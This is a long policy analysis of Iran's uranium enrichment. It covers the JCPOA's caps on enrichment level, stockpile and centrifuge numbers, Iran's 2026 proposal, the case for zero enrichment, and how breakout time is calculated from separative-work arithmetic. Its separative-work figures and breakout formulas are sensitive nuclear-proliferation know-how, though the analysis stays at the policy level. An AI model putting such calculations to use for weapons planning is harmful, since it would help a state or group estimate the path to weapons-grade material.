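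Goldston calculates that enriching the whole 440.9 kilograms to 90 percent would take only 564 SWU more, and concludes that Iran had already done 99 percent of the work. The 564 SWU figure corresponds to a last step that leaves tails at 20 percent. This step would produce about 252 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for the nine weapons he counts, and leave 189 kilograms of tails that represent over 7,000 SWU of earlier work. Enriching the same stock until the tails fell to the level of natural uranium would take about 1,200 SWU in total and produce 293 kilograms. That doubles the remaining work but lowers the share already done only to 98 percent, so his conclusion hardly changes.

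These are textbook values, and Iran's actual effort probably differed. The tails at Natanz in 2024 were enriched to as much as 2 percent, far above the textbook 0.3 percent. Up to 1.7 SWU had gone into each kilogram of these tails, and Iran could recover that work by using them as feed.

By the same arithmetic, if Iran blended the 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium down to 3.67 percent, the level the JCPOA allowed, it would have about 8.8 tonnes of reactor-grade material. That material would still contain about 41,000 SWU of work, so the blending would destroy only about a quarter of the work. But the work remaining to reach weapons grade would rise from about 1,200 SWU to more than 15,000. This thirteenfold increase supports Goldston's view that the offer is "extremely valuable", provided that the 8.8 tonnes are also limited or removed.

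### What the unit gives a drafter

A treaty drafter can use the SWU to measure a state's progress towards weapons-grade uranium without guessing the state's intentions. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* describes separative work as the amount of work that the laws of thermodynamics require for a given degree of sorting. Two states that start with the same stock and leave the same tails need the same number of SWU to reach 90 percent, whether they mean to build a bomb or a research reactor. Better engineers can shorten the breakout time by getting more SWU a year from their machines and wasting fewer of them, but they cannot reduce the number required.

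A cap on the enrichment level doesn't prevent most of the work toward a weapon, which happens at levels that any agreement allowing power-reactor fuel has to permit. Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 1,460 SWU from a stock of about 840 kilograms at 3.67 percent, which a state could accumulate without breaking the cap. The cap would also let it accumulate ten times as much, and with the larger stock it could leave more uranium-235 in the tails and do even less work for each weapon.

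## Combining caps on level, stockpile and capacity: the 2015 Iran agreement

In July 2015, Iran concluded the JCPOA with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agreement capped Iran's enrichment level, its stockpile of enriched uranium and the number of its centrifuges.

Iran already had a large programme. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts about 19,500 installed centrifuges, about 9,900 of them enriching uranium. *Update on Iran's Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium* (Albright, 2016) estimates that Iran had accumulated about 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent before the limits took effect on 16 January 2016. That was enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further.

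### The limits

The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) states the limits briefly. *Annex I*, available from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the details. The IR-1 in the table is Iran's first-generation centrifuge, and the other models are later designs.

| Subject | Limit | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% at most | January 2031 |
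| Stockpile | 300 kg of UF6 (202.8 kg of uranium) at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | January 2031 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1 machines at Natanz, in no more than 30 cascades | January 2026 |
| Fordow, the underground plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material | January 2031 |
| Other sites | No enrichment anywhere except Natanz | January 2031 |
| Research with uranium | Only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers, with no build-up of enriched uranium | January 2026 |
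| New machines | None of the IR-6 or IR-8 until January 2024, then up to 200 of each a year, without rotors | Complete machines from January 2026 |

Iran also agreed not to produce or acquire highly enriched uranium or uranium metal for 15 years. The Joint Commission, with members from all the parties, interpreted the terms and settled questions as they arose.

### Which loophole each limit closes

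If the agreement had capped only the enrichment level, Iran could within ten months have legally accumulated the 840 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium it needed for one weapon. The Joint Commission rated an IR-1 centrifuge at 1 SWU a year, and uranium at that level takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram, so 5,060 IR-1s could produce nearly 1,100 kilograms a year. Iran had already been producing faster than that, averaging 232 kilograms a month at below 5 percent between May 2012 and May 2014, according to the Washington Institute.

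The stockpile cap prevents this accumulation. The permitted 202.8 kilograms contain only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have to make most of a weapon's material from natural uranium. At full output the permitted centrifuges would fill the allowance in a little over two months, after which Iran had to sell the excess abroad in exchange for natural uranium or dilute it to the natural level. Iran reportedly avoided this for a time by feeding the centrifuges depleted uranium and enriching it only to the natural level, which did not count toward the cap.

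A stockpile cap also fails if the number of machines can grow. Making one weapon's worth from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU, which 5,060 IR-1s could do in about a year. The 19,500 machines Iran had installed could do it in a little over three months, even if all of them were IR-1s. The negotiators wanted breakout time to stay at a year or more, and they chose the caps on stock and machines to fit each other. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The State Of The Deal* (2019), Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions negotiator, estimated the effect of exceeding one of the caps. With 5,000 centrifuges and 1,200 kilograms at 3.67 percent, he said, Iran would be "about 5-6 months away, perhaps less".

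A cap on the number of centrifuges limits enrichment capacity only while every centrifuge does about the same work. A better centrifuge does the work of several IR-1s, so the agreement restricted research as well. Without that restriction, the same cap would have allowed more enrichment every year. The agreement also had to keep the research centrifuges from becoming a second enrichment plant. For the IR-6 and IR-8, Iran had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together, which let engineers test the machines without collecting enriched uranium.

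The agreement limited centrifuge manufacture because a state could otherwise build thousands of advanced centrifuges, store them and install them all once it decided to break out. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without its rotor, the part that spins, so the agreement allowed Iran to make casings two years before it could make complete machines.

Fordow posed a different problem because the plant lies deep inside a mountain, where an attack would be less likely to stop enrichment. Its centrifuges were few and old, but enrichment there would have weakened the response to a breach even if it added little to capacity. Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1s in the plant, some of them for making isotopes other than uranium. It stored its other surplus centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy them.

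### Where 3.67 percent came from

Little is recorded about why the limit was set at 3.67 percent rather than 3.5 or 4, and the agreement gives no reason. Nephew called 3.67 percent "a convenient figure" because power-reactor fuel is typically enriched to about that level, and said the exact number mattered less than the principle that lower is better.

That explanation fits power reactors in general better than it fits Iran's. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, said in 2019 that the country's only power reactor, at Bushehr, needs fuel enriched to about 5 percent, according to GBH's *Iran's Uranium Enrichment Breaks Nuclear Deal Limit. Here's What That Means* (2019). Russia supplied that fuel anyway. The agreement matches only one Iranian reactor to the 3.67 percent cap, the research reactor at Arak, which Iran was to rebuild to run on uranium enriched up to that level. But the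 new design was part of the same agreement, so the designers may have fitted the reactor to the cap.

Setting the enrichment cap at 3.67 percent rather than 4 made little difference. Uranium at 4 percent is only slightly closer to weapons grade, and a somewhat smaller stockpile would have made up for the difference. The cap was given to two decimal places, but the reasoning behind it was not that precise.

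### Gas, oxide and fuel plates

Uranium that has been turned from gas into solid oxide and sealed inside reactor fuel must be chemically converted back to gas before a centrifuge can enrich it further. This takes time and gives inspectors a chance to notice, so the agreement treated uranium differently depending on its chemical form.

The Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, runs on fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent, far above the cap. Iran had to make its existing uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent into fuel plates for this reactor, send it abroad or dilute it. Iran could receive new material only in batches of about 5 kilograms, and only after the IAEA had confirmed that it had used the previous batch. Iran also promised not to build a plant for turning fuel plates or scrap back into gas. The Joint Commission (2015) also required Iran to keep all the finished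 fuel slightly radioactive by irradiating it in the reactor, presumably because radioactive fuel is harder to handle and take apart.

Whether fuel at lower enrichment counted towards the 300 kilograms depended on where it came from. Russian fuel assemblies for Russian-built reactors did not count. Fuel made in Iran counted unless a technical group agreed that Iran could not readily convert it back into gas, for example because Iran would first have to remove impurities.

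### What counted towards 300 kilograms

The stockpile cap caused a dispute almost at once, over residual uranium in the pipes and tanks of an Iranian plant that turned enriched gas into oxide powder. Albright estimated that 100 to 200 kilograms of uranium remained there when the limits took effect. The higher figure would have used up the whole allowance. In its next report, the IAEA counted only 20 to 40 kilograms, the amount that Iran said it could recover.

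Albright wanted all of this residue counted. He argued that a government rushing to build a bomb would consider it worth recovering, even if a plant manager might write it off as not worth the cost.

The Joint Commission had already made some exemptions in private. On 6 January 2016, it decided that solid, liquid and sludge waste containing "unrecoverable" low-enriched uranium would not count toward the stockpile, provided that Iran built no plant to recover it for 15 years (IAEA, *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence*, 2017). Albright and Stricker (2016) made this public that September in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*. An official had told them that Iran would otherwise have been over the limit on the first day.

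Reporters questioned the State Department's spokesman, John Kirby, the same day. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions* (2016), he said the limit applied to "usable" uranium, which Iran could enrich further. A reporter read him the clause, which doesn't contain the word "usable". RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reported that the parties released the decisions that December to answer suspicions that Iran was cheating.

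The Joint Commission (2017) then adopted a better rule for the powder plant. Iran would run depleted uranium through the equipment until the output was no more enriched than natural uranium, and the IAEA would verify the result. The remaining residue would permanently stop counting toward the stockpile cap only after that. Inspectors can apply this test without relying on anyone's opinion about what is worth recovering.

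The amounts at stake were small compared with the tonnes Iran had shipped out. Even an extra 200 kilograms would have left Iran with about half the feed for one weapon. But the critics reasonably objected to the secrecy, which made a modest technical allowance look like a concession. They were also right that each exemption could become a precedent for a larger one. A 300-kilogram cap needs a definition of which material counts, and the parties to the JCPOA left part of that definition until after they had signed.

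### The expiry dates

The limits were to end in stages. From January 2026 Iran could have started replacing its IR-1 centrifuges with better machines, while the caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have stayed in place for five more years. The Congressional Research Service notes that breakout time would have begun to shrink then, because Iran would have had more capacity to enrich the same small stockpile.

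Capacity would still have been limited at first, because the Joint Commission planned to set the number of new cascades in years 11 to 13 by measured separative work. To measure this, the IAEA would choose a cascade at random, and Iran would run it on natural uranium at a steady rate for three hours. Both sides would weigh the product and the tails, and each would analyse half of the samples. A limit based on separative work is sounder than a count of machines because it still works when the machines improve.

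The main caps would have expired by 2031. Monitoring of centrifuge rotors would have continued until 2036 and monitoring of uranium ore until 2041, along with ordinary IAEA safeguards. The parties planned this gradual relaxation. In the preface to the agreement, they envisaged a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" to a commercial enrichment programme, and the other powers expected to gain confidence in Iran's peaceful aims over time. The limits gave that confidence time to develop, but the timetable did not make the end of any cap depend on it.

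*Iran's Enrichment 2015 vs. Today* (2025), published by JINSA, an American institute critical of the deal, cites President Trump's objection that the deal would eventually give Iran a "fully legitimated and industrial-scale enrichment program". The objection is accurate about the deal's timetable. Whether Iran would have used such a programme for weapons is unknown, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

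### Iran's proposal of February 2026

If the caps work together, a drafter can loosen one and tighten another, and proposals to do this predate the JCPOA. In March 2005 Iran presented a plan to European governments. The physicist Frank von Hippel recalled a suggestion from that time that Iran send its low-enriched uranium to Russia to be made into reactor fuel instead of stockpiling it. A British diplomat at the meeting said that "all of us were impressed", according to Common Dreams' *Iran Reveals Proposal Ensuring Against Nuclear Breakout* (2014). The Europeans did not accept the plan because the Bush administration insisted on no enrichment at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) outlined a similar bargain, in which capacity would start at up to about 10,000 SWU a year, roughly twice what the JCPOA allowed, and the product would go to Russia.

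Iran offered a bolder version of the trade at talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026. The fullest public account is *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), by Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports negotiated limits. She had not seen the text and relied on officials who knew its contents. By her account, Iran would have stopped enriching for several years and then resumed at up to 20 percent, to fuel research reactors. It would have used up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, accumulated no enriched gas and accepted broad IAEA oversight. The package also included the offer to dilute its 60 percent uranium. The United States and Israel began their strikes two days after the talks.

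Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, told reporters that the 20 percent ceiling showed a lack of seriousness. He said it was "more than five times" the JCPOA's level and would cut the time Iran needed for a bomb by two months. He also thought Iran was using the Tehran reactor as a pretext for stockpiling.

In a reply first published in March, Davenport argues that Witkoff focused on the enrichment level and misjudged the risk, which depends just as much on the number and quality of the centrifuges and on how much enriched gas is available to feed them. He seems to have ignored the offer to accumulate no enriched gas. She points out that Iran had 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent at the Tehran reactor, enough to run it for seven or eight years, all in fuel assemblies that the IAEA had publicly reported. Based on separative work calculations, a weapon would take about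 130 kilograms of such uranium. Iran would also first have to turn the fuel back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the conversion plant in June 2025.

She writes that the proposal, as presented, was not restrictive enough to be an effective barrier to a weapon and was probably an opening bid. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought 20 percent was "a lot of enrichment" when the premise of the talks had been "zero or something very, very limited".

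A rough calculation supports her on the enrichment level and suggests a stronger objection than Witkoff's, which is the plant's capacity. If each of the 30 cascades had about 170 machines, as the JCPOA's did, and an IR-6 does five times the work of an IR-1, the plant could do about 25,000 SWU a year. It could then make enough enriched uranium for a weapon from natural uranium alone in two to three months. Lowering the ceiling to 3.67 percent would not change that time, but cutting the number of cascades to six would increase it to about a year.

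The ceiling would matter a great deal if Iran broke its promise not to accumulate gas. Once Iran had stockpiled 130 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, the same plant could enrich it to weapons grade in about a week. The proposal's safety therefore depended on how soon inspectors would detect a buildup, and Davenport reports that the negotiators never discussed monitoring in detail.

### The case for zero enrichment

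Other critics reject the idea of balancing caps. On the day of the Geneva talks, Mark Dubowitz and Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, published *Reported U.S. Demands on Iran Fall Short of Eliminating Tehran's Threat* (2026). They wanted a permanent ban on enrichment, the destruction of Iran's ability to make centrifuges, and unrestricted inspections. They argued that even "token" enrichment to 1 percent would be a grave mistake, because reaching that level takes about half the technical effort of reaching weapons grade.

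By the separative work formula, that share is 43 percent if the later stages leave tails at the natural level, but only 18 percent if they leave tails at 0.3 percent. The higher share also assumes that Iran has collected more than eight tonnes of 1 percent uranium for each weapon. Under a stockpile cap like the JCPOA's, Iran would have about a fortieth of that. A token programme with a small stock is therefore much less advanced than "half the effort" suggests.

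Their better argument concerns the plant and the people who run it: "Once enrichment infrastructure exists, escalation is a political decision, not a technical hurdle." In August 2017, with the JCPOA in force, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said it could resume enriching to 20 percent at Fordow within five days, according to MEMRI's *Head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization*. He was making a threat and may have exaggerated, but the agreement had left the centrifuges at Fordow. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, concluded from Iran's actions after 2018 that "what Iran takes apart, it can put back together quickly".

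Knowledge is even harder to reverse. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials estimated Iran's breakout time would have stayed below a year even if it had returned to the JCPOA's limits, because of what it had learned from running advanced centrifuges. The same caps would therefore have led to a shorter breakout time than they did in 2016.

FDD objects to expiry dates because a government that keeps its enrichment plants can wait until the limits end or until a less determined opponent takes office. Dubowitz and Stricker say any deal would in practice expire in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. They trace the error of letting Iran keep enrichment to the 2013 interim agreement, which already promised Iran a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits" (Arms Control Association, *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*).

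A permanent ban on enrichment would have two advantages: any working plant would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to argue about residue in pipes, and the state would have to rebuild its machines before it could start enriching. But it is hard to get a government to accept a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025) calls the demand unnecessary and unrealistic. Iran regards enrichment as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2026 it turned down Witkoff's offer of free reactor fuel for life. Davenport adds that Iran had little reason to trust an American promise of fuel after the United States had left one agreement and bombed Iran during talks on another.

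The experience of 2005 also counts against insisting on zero enrichment. The United States refused to accept any enrichment when Iran's programme was small, and ten years later it was negotiating limits on a programme with 19,500 centrifuges. This does not prove that Iran would have kept to a deal in 2005, but the drawbacks of demanding a ban include the years in which no limit applies.

A ban would not rule out a secret plant either. The US government has previously judged that Iran was more likely to make bomb material in a hidden facility than a declared one. Caps and a ban both rely on inspectors to find such a plant, and Iran's engineers would know how to build one in either case.

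## Computing breakout time and knowing its errors

American negotiators judged each possible combination of caps by the breakout time it would leave Iran. The calculation takes a few lines, but choosing its inputs is harder. In the summer of 2020, published estimates for the same Iranian programme ranged from three to six months.

### The calculation

An analyst works through five steps:

1. Fix the target quantity, meaning how much uranium counts as one weapon's worth and at what enrichment level.
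2. Credit the stockpile with the separative work it already contains.
3. Subtract that credit from the work needed to make the target from natural uranium.
4. Divide what remains by the number of SWU the state's centrifuges can do in a year.
5. Add the time needed to prepare the plant and bring any extra machines into use.

In one line:

Breakout time = (work for the target − work in the stockpile) / annual capacity + set-up time

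If the stockpile alone is large enough and enriched enough to yield the target, the analyst skips the subtraction and calculates the work directly from that stock.

### Iran under the 2015 limits

The JCPOA let Iran keep 202.8 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent and enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. Each machine was officially rated at 1 SWU a year but seems to have done slightly less in practice. In March 2025 Albright and colleagues put the capacity of Iran's roughly 7,200 installed IR-1s at 6,500 SWU a year, which is about 0.9 each. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, gave a range of 0.75 to 1 in a 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute. At 0.9 SWU each, the permitted machines could do about 4,550 SWU a year.

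Making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes about 4,820 SWU. The permitted stockpile already accounts for about 940 SWU, leaving 3,880, which would take the centrifuges a little over 10 months. If the target is instead one significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, Iran would need 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium. The remaining work rises to about 4,420 SWU and the time to nearly 12 months.

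The White House promised a breakout time of "at least one year" in its April 2015 summary, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The simple calculation gives slightly less than a year for either target, though adding a few weeks for set-up would bring the larger one up to a year. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, by the Wisconsin Project, which runs Iran Watch, also gives one year for 5,060 centrifuges. It gives 10 months for 6,104 machines, the total Iran could keep installed, and 6.8 months for 9,000. These figures imply about 0.8 SWU per machine and about 4,000 SWU of remaining work, which is close to the result above.

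The same White House summary put Iran's breakout time before the deal at 2 to 3 months. Iran then had about 9,900 centrifuges enriching uranium and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium to feed them. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from 3.67 percent uranium takes about 1,310 SWU if the waste is left at the natural level. Those centrifuges could do that in slightly less than two months, so the White House estimate allows up to about a month for set-up. In his fact sheet, Heinonen calculated that 9,000 IR-1s would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium but only three starting from Iran's enriched stock.

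### Iran in June 2025

Ten years later, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which needed little further work to reach 90 percent. With tails at 20 percent, Iran could produce 25 kilograms at 90 percent from about 44 kilograms of that stock, using about 56 SWU. Reducing the tails to the level of natural uranium would lower the feed to 38 kilograms but raise the work to about 100 SWU.

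Albright and colleagues estimated that the centrifuges enriching uranium in early 2025 could do 43,800 SWU a year, or 120 a day. At that rate, the enrichment would take half a day. This is a lower bound, because Iran could not usefully have run all of those centrifuges on so small a batch. The 1,660 IR-6 centrifuges installed at Fordow, at about 5 SWU a year each, would have needed two or three days on their own. Albright and colleagues estimated less than a week for the first 25 kilograms, and the Defense Intelligence Agency also wrote "probably less than one week" in its *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025).

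So little separative work is left that most of that week is an allowance for preparation. Doubling the work or halving the number of machines would not change the answer enough for a government to notice.

### How the estimates moved

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and breakout time fell quickly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) put it at 3.8 months in February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months, though few published estimates include a range. In June 2020, a leaked assessment for Israel's defence minister gave six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), by Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson.

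According to the Congressional Research Service, by March 2022 a State Department official was putting Iran's breakout time at "as little as one week". JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) quotes Secretary of State Antony Blinken as saying in July 2024 that "one or two weeks" was probably realistic. Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium had more than tripled between the two statements, so the longer estimate can't reflect a weaker programme. The two officials were probably making different assumptions, or one was being more careful.

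Forecasts of breakout time also changed. In 2015 the Institute for Science and International Security forecast a breakout time of six months in year 13 of the JCPOA. After the Associated Press obtained Iran's confidential enrichment plan, the Institute cut that forecast to four months in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Program* gave a forecast of only days or weeks after year 15 if Iran expanded its program as planned.

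### Where the errors come from

The table shows how much the breakout time under the 2015 limits changes when one assumption is varied. The first row assumes 25 kilograms at 90 percent, 0.9 SWU per machine, tails at 0.3 percent and no set-up time.

| Assumption changed | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 months |
| Target is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | 11.6 months |
| Each machine does 0.75 SWU a year | 12.3 months |
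| Each machine does 1 SWU a year | 9.2 months |
| Tails at 0.5 percent | 8.4 months |
| Another 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, hidden | 6.5 months |
| 14,000 stored machines start after six months | 7.1 months |
| 14,000 stored machines start on the first day | 2.7 months |

Reasonable people could disagree about what to assume for the target, the machines and the tails. Breakout takes 7.5 months under the assumptions that make it shortest and 14 months under those that make it longest.

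**Target quantity.** Davenport and Masterson think that Iran, which has never built a nuclear weapon, might need more than a significant quantity to allow for waste. The definition of breakout can also change the answer completely. In June 2022 Albright and Burkhard wrote that breakout time was zero because Iran had 43.1 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent, slightly more than a significant quantity of HEU. They thought Iran could make an explosive from it without enriching it further. In the same article they wrote that Iran would need a few weeks to enrich the material to 90 percent. Both statements can be true, but breakout time usually refers to the second.

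**Machine performance.** More than a decade of IAEA reports covers the IR-1, and Davenport and Masterson cite a New York Times report that the United States had its own set of IR-1s to test its assumptions. Less is known about how later machines perform. For the IR-2m and IR-4, the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives 3 to 5 SWU a year, and The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* gives 4 to 5.

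Confusing units causes avoidable mistakes in breakout estimates. The Washington Institute notes that analysts quote SWU for either kilograms of uranium or kilograms of UF6, and the same centrifuge's rating is about 50% higher in UF6 terms. Stockpile figures are also confused this way. The Congressional Research Service describes Iran's 440.9 kilograms as a mass of UF6, but the IAEA's figure is the mass of the uranium in the gas. If it were the mass of UF6, the stockpile would be enough for about seven weapons instead of ten.

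Leaving 0.5 percent uranium-235 in the tails shortens breakout by nearly two months, but Iran would need about 7.6 tonnes of natural uranium already converted to gas instead of 3.8.

**Set-up time** is the largest known source of error in the JCPOA figure. In *The Iran Deal's Fatal Flaw* (2015), a New York Times opinion article, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that Iran could reach a bomb faster than the one-year estimate, which counted only the 5,060 working centrifuges and ignored about 14,000 more that Iran could keep as spares. The spares did matter, but Iran would first have to connect them and bring them up to speed, as Kuperman acknowledged.

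The time that would take was a guess. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) reports that specialists could not find even a hypothetical way of disabling the machines that would take more than six months to undo. If all the spares came into use after exactly six months, breakout would take about seven months. A slower, more gradual return would bring the figure back towards ten months.

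Every estimate assumes that analysts know about all of a state's centrifuges and enriched uranium. FPRI cites a warning from Heinonen that Iran might have thousands of undeclared IR-2m centrifuges, or parts for them, which no formula can correct for. An extra 300 kilograms of hidden low-enriched uranium would also cut breakout time under the JCPOA by more than a third.

After the strikes of June 2025, even the size of the declared programme became uncertain. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency found that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, according to Fortune (2025), but the White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". According to later American assessments, the three enrichment plants known to be operating had been destroyed or badly damaged. Iran still has its 60 percent uranium, as far as anyone knows, and needs very few SWU to finish enriching it. But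 analysts can't calculate how long that would take without knowing how many working centrifuges are left, because they have to divide the SWU needed by the centrifuges' total capacity.

### From enriched gas to a weapon

At the end of breakout, a state's weapons-grade uranium is still a gas in a cylinder. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into metal, shaping the metal, combining it with separately developed components, and fitting the result to a missile or another delivery system. Politicians and journalists often confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a deliverable weapon, which makes a bomb seem closer than it is.

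When the JCPOA talks ended, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year to build a nuclear weapon, not counting the time to produce the uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service. They assumed Iran could do this work while it produced the uranium, so the total was also about a year. The slower of the two tasks largely determines when the weapon is ready, and for most of the past decade the slower task was building the weapon.

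By May 2026 the estimates had changed again. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that before the June 2025 war American agencies believed Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change that. The story's sources were anonymous and said some agencies' assessments differed from the broad consensus.

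| Period | Breakout time | Time to a usable weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the limits | 2 to 3 months | About a year |
| JCPOA limits in force | At least a year | About a year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as a week | About a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than a week | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | Unclear | 9 months to a year |

Between the second and fourth rows, breakout time fell by a factor of about fifty, while the time to a weapon fell by a factor of two to four. Someone who followed only breakout time would have badly overestimated how much closer Iran had come to a bomb.

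Estimates of the time needed to build the weapon are much less certain, however. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran would need "several months", without explaining his assumptions. Eleven months earlier, a State Department official had said about a year. The Israeli assessment of June 2020 allowed about two years. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable measure of engineers' skill. Albright told Reuters that Israel's killing of leading Iranian scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended.

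That difference partly explains why negotiators concentrated on uranium. A state can build the other components in small workshops, which are easier to hide than a large enrichment plant. Once it has the uranium, the remaining work is harder for other governments to observe, so the months that work takes are a less reliable margin than their length suggests.

### Objections to the measure

Critics attacked the idea of breakout time while the JCPOA was still under negotiation. They included supporters of a deal as well as opponents.

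In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Washington was guarding against the wrong danger. He counted six states that the IAEA had caught breaking their commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden their work, and he wrote that none had openly seized material that inspectors were monitoring. He thought a secret route to a bomb, which he called "sneak-out", was likelier, and was willing to let Iran keep more centrifuges in return for better ways of finding secret plants. The International Crisis Group made a similar point.

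North Korea fits his description less well than the others. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors, and then extracted plutonium from fuel they had been monitoring. States may avoid using declared plants for breakout because inspectors would notice quickly and governments would have time to react. That would explain the historical pattern and also support limits on those plants, since using them would look more attractive if breakout took only a few days.

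The two routes are also connected, because a secret plant needs uranium to enrich. A small hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year would need nearly five years to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. If the state could divert enough 3.67 percent uranium from its declared stock, the plant would need about 16 months, and with enough 60 percent uranium it would need about three weeks. Caps on the declared stock therefore slow a secret programme too, but they don't help inspectors find it.

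In a November 2014 article carried by the Council for a Livable World, Jim Walsh and Aron Bernstein wrote that defining breakout by one bomb "makes little practical sense", because a state that tested its only bomb would have none left. FPRI, which was hostile to the deal, agreed that a dash for a single bomb would be irrational. It thought even three bombs' worth might not be enough, since the first test could fail.

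Walsh and Bernstein said that defining breakout as enough uranium for two bombs instead of one would double the breakout time. Under the JCPOA limits, the time would slightly more than double, from 10 months to 23, because Iran's stockpile would shorten the time only for the first bomb. In 2025 the change would have made almost no difference. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for seven weapons in three weeks using only its February stock of 60 percent uranium, and enough for more than ten in a month by also using its other enriched uranium. The breakout time for one bomb doesn't show this difference, so an agreement should also state how soon a fifth or tenth could follow.

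In Slate's *The Trouble With "Breakout Capacity"* (2014), Greg Thielmann and Robert Wright proposed replacing the concept with "effective breakout capacity", the time a state would need to produce a weapon it could deliver. This is closer to what governments fear, but the result would depend on the estimates for building the weapon, which are the least reliable available.

FPRI also objected that Iran could stay within the stockpile cap only by regularly exporting or diluting its new uranium, so it could exceed the cap simply by stopping. It could then blame a breakdown or a late shipment. With the permitted centrifuges, the stock would grow by about 80 kilograms a month, and other governments would lose a month of warning for each month they accepted the excuse. After three months, a ten-month breakout time would leave them only seven months of warning. A limit on centrifuges is harder to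 breach this way because the state would have to install more centrifuges.

Other objections concern the one-year goal. Robert Einhorn, who had worked on Iran at the State Department, said in May 2014 that the required breakout time would "come down to a political judgment", according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). He had heard proposals ranging from six months or less to two years. FPRI quotes Gary Samore, formerly President Obama's arms control coordinator, as saying that the administration needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and to allies. FPRI also doubted that a longer breakout time was worth much, because the United States or Israel would need only weeks to bomb the plants and Iran's leaders were unlikely to negotiate during a dash for the bomb.

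Davenport and Masterson made the broader objection that breakout time measures what a state can do but not what it intends. In the year before they wrote, Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to between three and six. Yet Iran had announced its breaches to the IAEA in advance and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. They also worried that a short breakout time could be used to argue for military strikes, which might persuade Iran to build a weapon. More recently, in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), Acton put the odds of an Iranian weapon within three years at 50 percent. His estimate includes a judgement about intentions, but an agreement cannot set a limit on a forecast as it can on breakout time.

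### Why negotiators used it anyway

In a September 2021 email to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department official defended breakout time as "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals and a framework for negotiating the technical measures on enrichment, but did not present it as a forecast of what Iran would do.

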